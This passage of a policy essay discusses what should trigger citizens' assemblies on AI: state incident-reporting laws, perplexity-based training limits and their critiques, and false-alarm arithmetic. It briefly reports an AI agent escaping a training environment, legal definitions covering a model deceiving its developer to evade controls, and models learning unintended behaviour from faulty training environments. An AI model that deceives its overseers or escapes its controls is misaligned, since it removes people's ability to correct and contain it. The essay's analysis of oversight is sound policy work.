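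None of these signals calls for public deliberation. According to an analysis for the California Assembly, the state's incident reports are meant for tracking severe events and dealing with them in time, which is a job for officials. The New York law requires large developers to explain how they use outside evaluators, but not how they consult the public. Proposals for new laws have the same gap. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) goes through five principles for AI legislation from Anthropic's Dario Amodei, all of which concern what companies and inspectors do: risk assessment, testing and auditing, evaluators inside the companies, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and pacing the leading developers.

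An assembly's organisers could not watch for incident reports themselves, because California exempts the reports from its public records law. From January 2027 the state's emergency office must send the legislature and governor a yearly summary of anonymised, combined information, and New York's equivalent begins a year later. If a model caused serious harm in February 2027, the company would have to tell California within 15 days, but the summary covering the case might not appear until January 2028. A legislature could shorten that delay by requiring the office to tell a citizens' panel within a month that an incident had occurred and what kind it was, without releasing the technical details.

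Members of the public in both states can also report incidents. California's office must review developers' reports, but it only "may" review the public's. New York's act gives individuals no right to sue, according to IRMI, a publisher on insurance and risk.

The definitions would also leave out many warning signs, which could include events serious enough to make a company stop work. New York counts theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) or loss of control over a model as a reportable incident only if someone dies or is injured. It also counts harm from a "catastrophic risk", meaning one that could seriously hurt more than 50 people or cost more than a billion dollars. The last kind of incident is a model deceiving its developer to get round its controls in a way that materially raises such a risk. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI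 can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models in September 2026 after an AI agent escaped from a closed training environment. If New York's law had been in force, an escape that hurt nobody would have counted only if the agent had used deception and the risk of catastrophe had risen materially.

Both state laws also filter models by size, covering those that took more than 10<sup>26</sup> arithmetic operations to train. In January 2025, Caputo warned in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* that governments were writing rules on the assumption that greater scale brings greater ability, just as companies were turning to other methods. If a company can make a model more capable without scaling up its training, that model could match the largest ones and still fall below the threshold. California encourages but does not require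 developers to report incidents with smaller models, so the state might never learn of one involving such a model.

Capability levels in company frameworks could trigger an assembly earlier than any incident report could, since companies test models before releasing them. However, each company defines its own levels, runs the tests and decides whether a model has reached them. New York will require large developers to publish their thresholds and to send the state a confidential summary, normally every three months, of the risks from models they use internally. Those summaries would be the earliest warning available to any government.

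### The dispute over perplexity

In late November 2026 OpenAI's leaders suggested a common yardstick for all the leading companies, based on perplexity. A language model gives a probability to each possible next piece of text, and perplexity measures how well it does this on text it has not seen. Lower is better. A perplexity of 2 means that the model's uncertainty is, on average, the same as in a choice between two equally likely pieces. Researchers usually give the logarithm of perplexity, also called pretraining loss because it comes from the first stage of training, when a model learns from a vast body of text.

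In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed the measure as a basis for shared safety standards and published the company's own scores as a start. Developers would agree not to cross a limit until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. He expects new transformative abilities when log-perplexity reaches about 0.68 to 0.7 (a perplexity of about 2, if he uses natural logarithms), but does not know what they will be. Eight days later, *People must remain in control of the future*, an OpenAI post signed by Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, took up the idea of limits that loosen as safeguards improve. According to Constantin, they did not say where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a company that broke it. They wrote that society must decide how far AI should exceed human intelligence, the kind of question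 that suits an assembly.

The scores show how useful such a signal could be, and how late outsiders would get it. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fits two straight lines to OpenAI's data. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until a break in February 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after it, seven times as fast. OpenAI published the data on 22 November, nine months after the break. At the new rate, log-perplexity fell by about 0.12 in those nine months, more than in the whole period from 2022 to the break. An assembly that relied on published scores would have missed the start of the largest acceleration on record by this measure, which OpenAI's staff could see as it happened.

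Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Kaplan welcomed the data and published Anthropic's own, but saw three drawbacks in using loss as a limit. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), gives the supporting figures. Loss does not reflect reinforcement learning, the second stage of training, in which a model practises tasks and gets feedback on the results. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss but scored 127 and 142.5 on a general index of capability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 to o3's 149, so a limit on loss would have stopped the weaker model first.

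Kaplan's second objection is that a company could easily make its loss look worse without weakening the model. He also expects that a limit on the first stage would push companies to do more in the second, where he sees a greater risk of models learning behavior their makers did not intend. Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement-learning environments, and it has evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents.

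Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, also points out that companies cut text into pieces of different sizes, which makes their losses per piece hard to compare. If two models each have a total loss of 90 on the same passage, but one company cuts it into 100 pieces and the other into 150, the first reports 0.9 per piece and the second 0.6. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters would solve this problem.

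Cheating is harder to fix. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) describes a very capable model that never uses the letter Z. The model gives zero probability to any text containing a Z, so its perplexity is infinite and it looks incapable. An auditor would catch that trick, but probably not every subtler one, and a company that changed its training method for good reasons might appear to be cheating. The paper still supports the limit as a first standard that others could improve, provided an outside party judges compliance.

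These objections are weaker against using perplexity to call an assembly than against using it as a limit. A company that crosses a limit has to stop training and could fall behind its competitors, so it has a strong motive to cheat. If crossing the line only means that 30 citizens meet to review some rules, the motive is much smaller, though a company that expects the citizens to be critical would still have some. Errors also do less harm. A limit that stopped GPT-4.5 and let o3 through would have been a bad outcome, while calling an assembly one model too early would have wasted some money and some of the citizens' time.

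Another weakness of perplexity as a trigger is that it would determine when an assembly meets but not what it should discuss. Even Pachocki cannot predict what abilities will arrive at 0.7, so an organiser could tell members only that AI had improved. Measures closer to everyday decisions would help. Kaplan wants to track a model's overall ability after training, how well it can evade monitoring and how much AI speeds up AI research. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* already reports how much of the company's research AI performs, how well people oversee its AI agents and how it divides its computing power. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, likewise thinks that AI's share of development work and the quality of monitoring deserve at least as much attention as performance. If the share of agents' actions that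 anyone oversees fell, an assembly could consider what AI agents should be allowed to do without a person checking.

All of these figures come from the companies. Anthropic plans to bring in outside evaluators to monitor them and report incidents, which would make bad figures harder to hide. But evaluators may not be free to publish what they find. Anthropic redacted parts of METR's assessment, although METR could at least disclose that there were redactions. A trigger that relied on the companies' internal measurements would need a similar rule, under which refusing to publish a figure would itself be a reason for the assembly to meet.

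### The arithmetic of false alarms

Any measured trigger will sometimes fire when nothing important has changed. Suppose a government checks an indicator of AI capability every month, and in a quiet month there is a 10% chance that it falsely signals a jump. Over a quiet year that makes an average of 12 × 0.1 = 1.2 needless assemblies. East Belgium, even with permanent staff, manages only about one assembly a year, so false alarms alone would take up all the capacity of a body that size. About a third of quiet years would have two or more false alarms.

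Suppose a real jump occurs in one month of the year and the indicator has an 80% chance of detecting it. The other 11 months produce 1.1 false alarms on average. The indicator would then trigger an average of 1.9 assemblies a year, more than half of them because of false alarms.

Checking quarterly with the same error rate reduces false alarms to 0.4 in a quiet year, but it can leave a jump unnoticed for up to three months, enough time for a full doubling at the fast rate. The organisers could also require a second, separate signal before convening an assembly, or send each alarm to a small standing panel that decides whether to convene one. The table assumes that the second indicator is as good as the first and errs independently, and that the panel rejects 80% of false alarms and accepts 90% of real ones.

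| Design | Needless assemblies a year | Chance that a real jump leads to an assembly | Assemblies a year, in all |
|---|---|---|---|
| One indicator | 1.1 | 80% | 1.9 |
| Two indicators that must agree | 0.11 | 64% | 0.75 |
| One indicator, then a panel | 0.22 | 72% | 0.94 |

Requiring two indicators almost eliminates false alarms but misses more than a third of real jumps. The result also depends on the errors being independent, which they often won't be, since two indexes built from overlapping sets of tests will tend to be wrong at the same time. If the second index repeated half of the first one's false alarms, there would be 0.55 needless assemblies a year instead of 0.11.

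Two good indicators can also give different dates for the same change. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the research group's own index began to rise 90% faster in April 2024. METR's time horizon shows a 40% speed-up starting that October. A rule that required both signals would have triggered an assembly six months later than a rule that required only the first. Organisers could avoid most of that delay by doing the easy preparation after the first signal, such as updating the briefing and asking members whether they are still free, and sending the invitation after the second.

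The panel is about as reliable as its members' judgement, which nobody has measured for a group of this kind, so the 80% and 90% are guesses. If the panel turned away only half the false alarms, the total would rise to about 1.3 assemblies a year, again more than the body could handle.

An assembly called by mistake could still be of some use. Its members could spend a weekend checking whether last year's rules fit this year's systems, and would sometimes find one that didn't. The greater burden falls on the officials, who have to answer each report and will take less care over the third in a year than over the first.

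### Automatic or discretionary

An automatic trigger makes it harder for people who don't want an assembly to prevent one. Macron announced the French convention only after five months of protest, and Snohomish's assembly began with a non-profit looking for a government willing to try one. A county with a more serious AI problem and less interested councillors would not have had an assembly. Automatic triggers also let staff and officials plan ahead.

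But a politician who decides to call an assembly has a personal stake in it, which matters when the report arrives. Macron broke part of his promise to the French convention, but because he had made it, he had to answer the members in public and meet them again. A minister who receives a report because an index passed 150 has made no such promise. An automatic trigger therefore needs to come with an automatic duty to reply, or ministers will ignore the reports. A fixed trigger will also miss changes its designers didn't foresee, such as a small model that matches the largest ones.

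Automatic triggers and human judgment can be combined if every alarm automatically reaches a panel that decides whether to call an assembly. For example, a standing panel of 24 former assembly members could meet monthly, and any incident notice, crossed threshold or petition would go on its next agenda without anyone's permission. This would add little delay if the panel could also meet online within two weeks. The panel would decide whether the change raises a question of values that existing rules leave open, and write that question. Judging whether a model is dangerous would be left to specialists. If the panel declined to call an assembly, it would publish its reasons.

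With a simple majority, an opponent needs 12 of the 24 members to block an assembly, since a tie fails. If eight votes are enough to convene one, the opponent needs 17. The lower threshold makes it easier for a determined minority to call assemblies that most members think pointless. But for AI, missing a jump in capabilities is probably worse than holding an unnecessary assembly, provided the body has the capacity to run one. The panel's members, like East Belgium's, would depend heavily on staff for information, and neither rule would work if a company or the secretariat captured the panel.

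If a yearly session were guaranteed, suppressing an alarm could postpone an assembly but not prevent it. Between sessions, an emergency recall would bring members back for an urgent question. If the body could hold only one recall a year and a raw indicator triggered it, there would be a 47% chance that a false alarm had used it up by the end of June. A jump in July would then have to wait for the yearly session, so the recall should also require the panel's judgement first.

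### Thresholds attached to a rule

Besides tracking general measures of AI progress, a government can watch for a specific change that an assembly has said should prompt a review of its rule. In the earlier example of benefit claims, where an official could check 40 decisions a day and the system produced 30, the assembly could ask to meet again when the system reached 35 a day.

If output per official grew by 3% a month, it would reach 35 in about five months and 40 in almost ten. That gap of about 19 weeks would give a panel recruited in advance time to complete its 16-week timetable. At 10% a month, the gap would shrink to six weeks, and the members would need an earlier warning or a temporary limit on the system's use.

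The government already has this number because it uses the system. No AI company can redact it, and members can see from it exactly what they are meeting to discuss. The department itself is the likely source of trouble, because a manager who did not want the rule reopened could record two cases as one, or declare on paper that officials can check 50 cases a day. An auditor outside the department would therefore have to do the counting.
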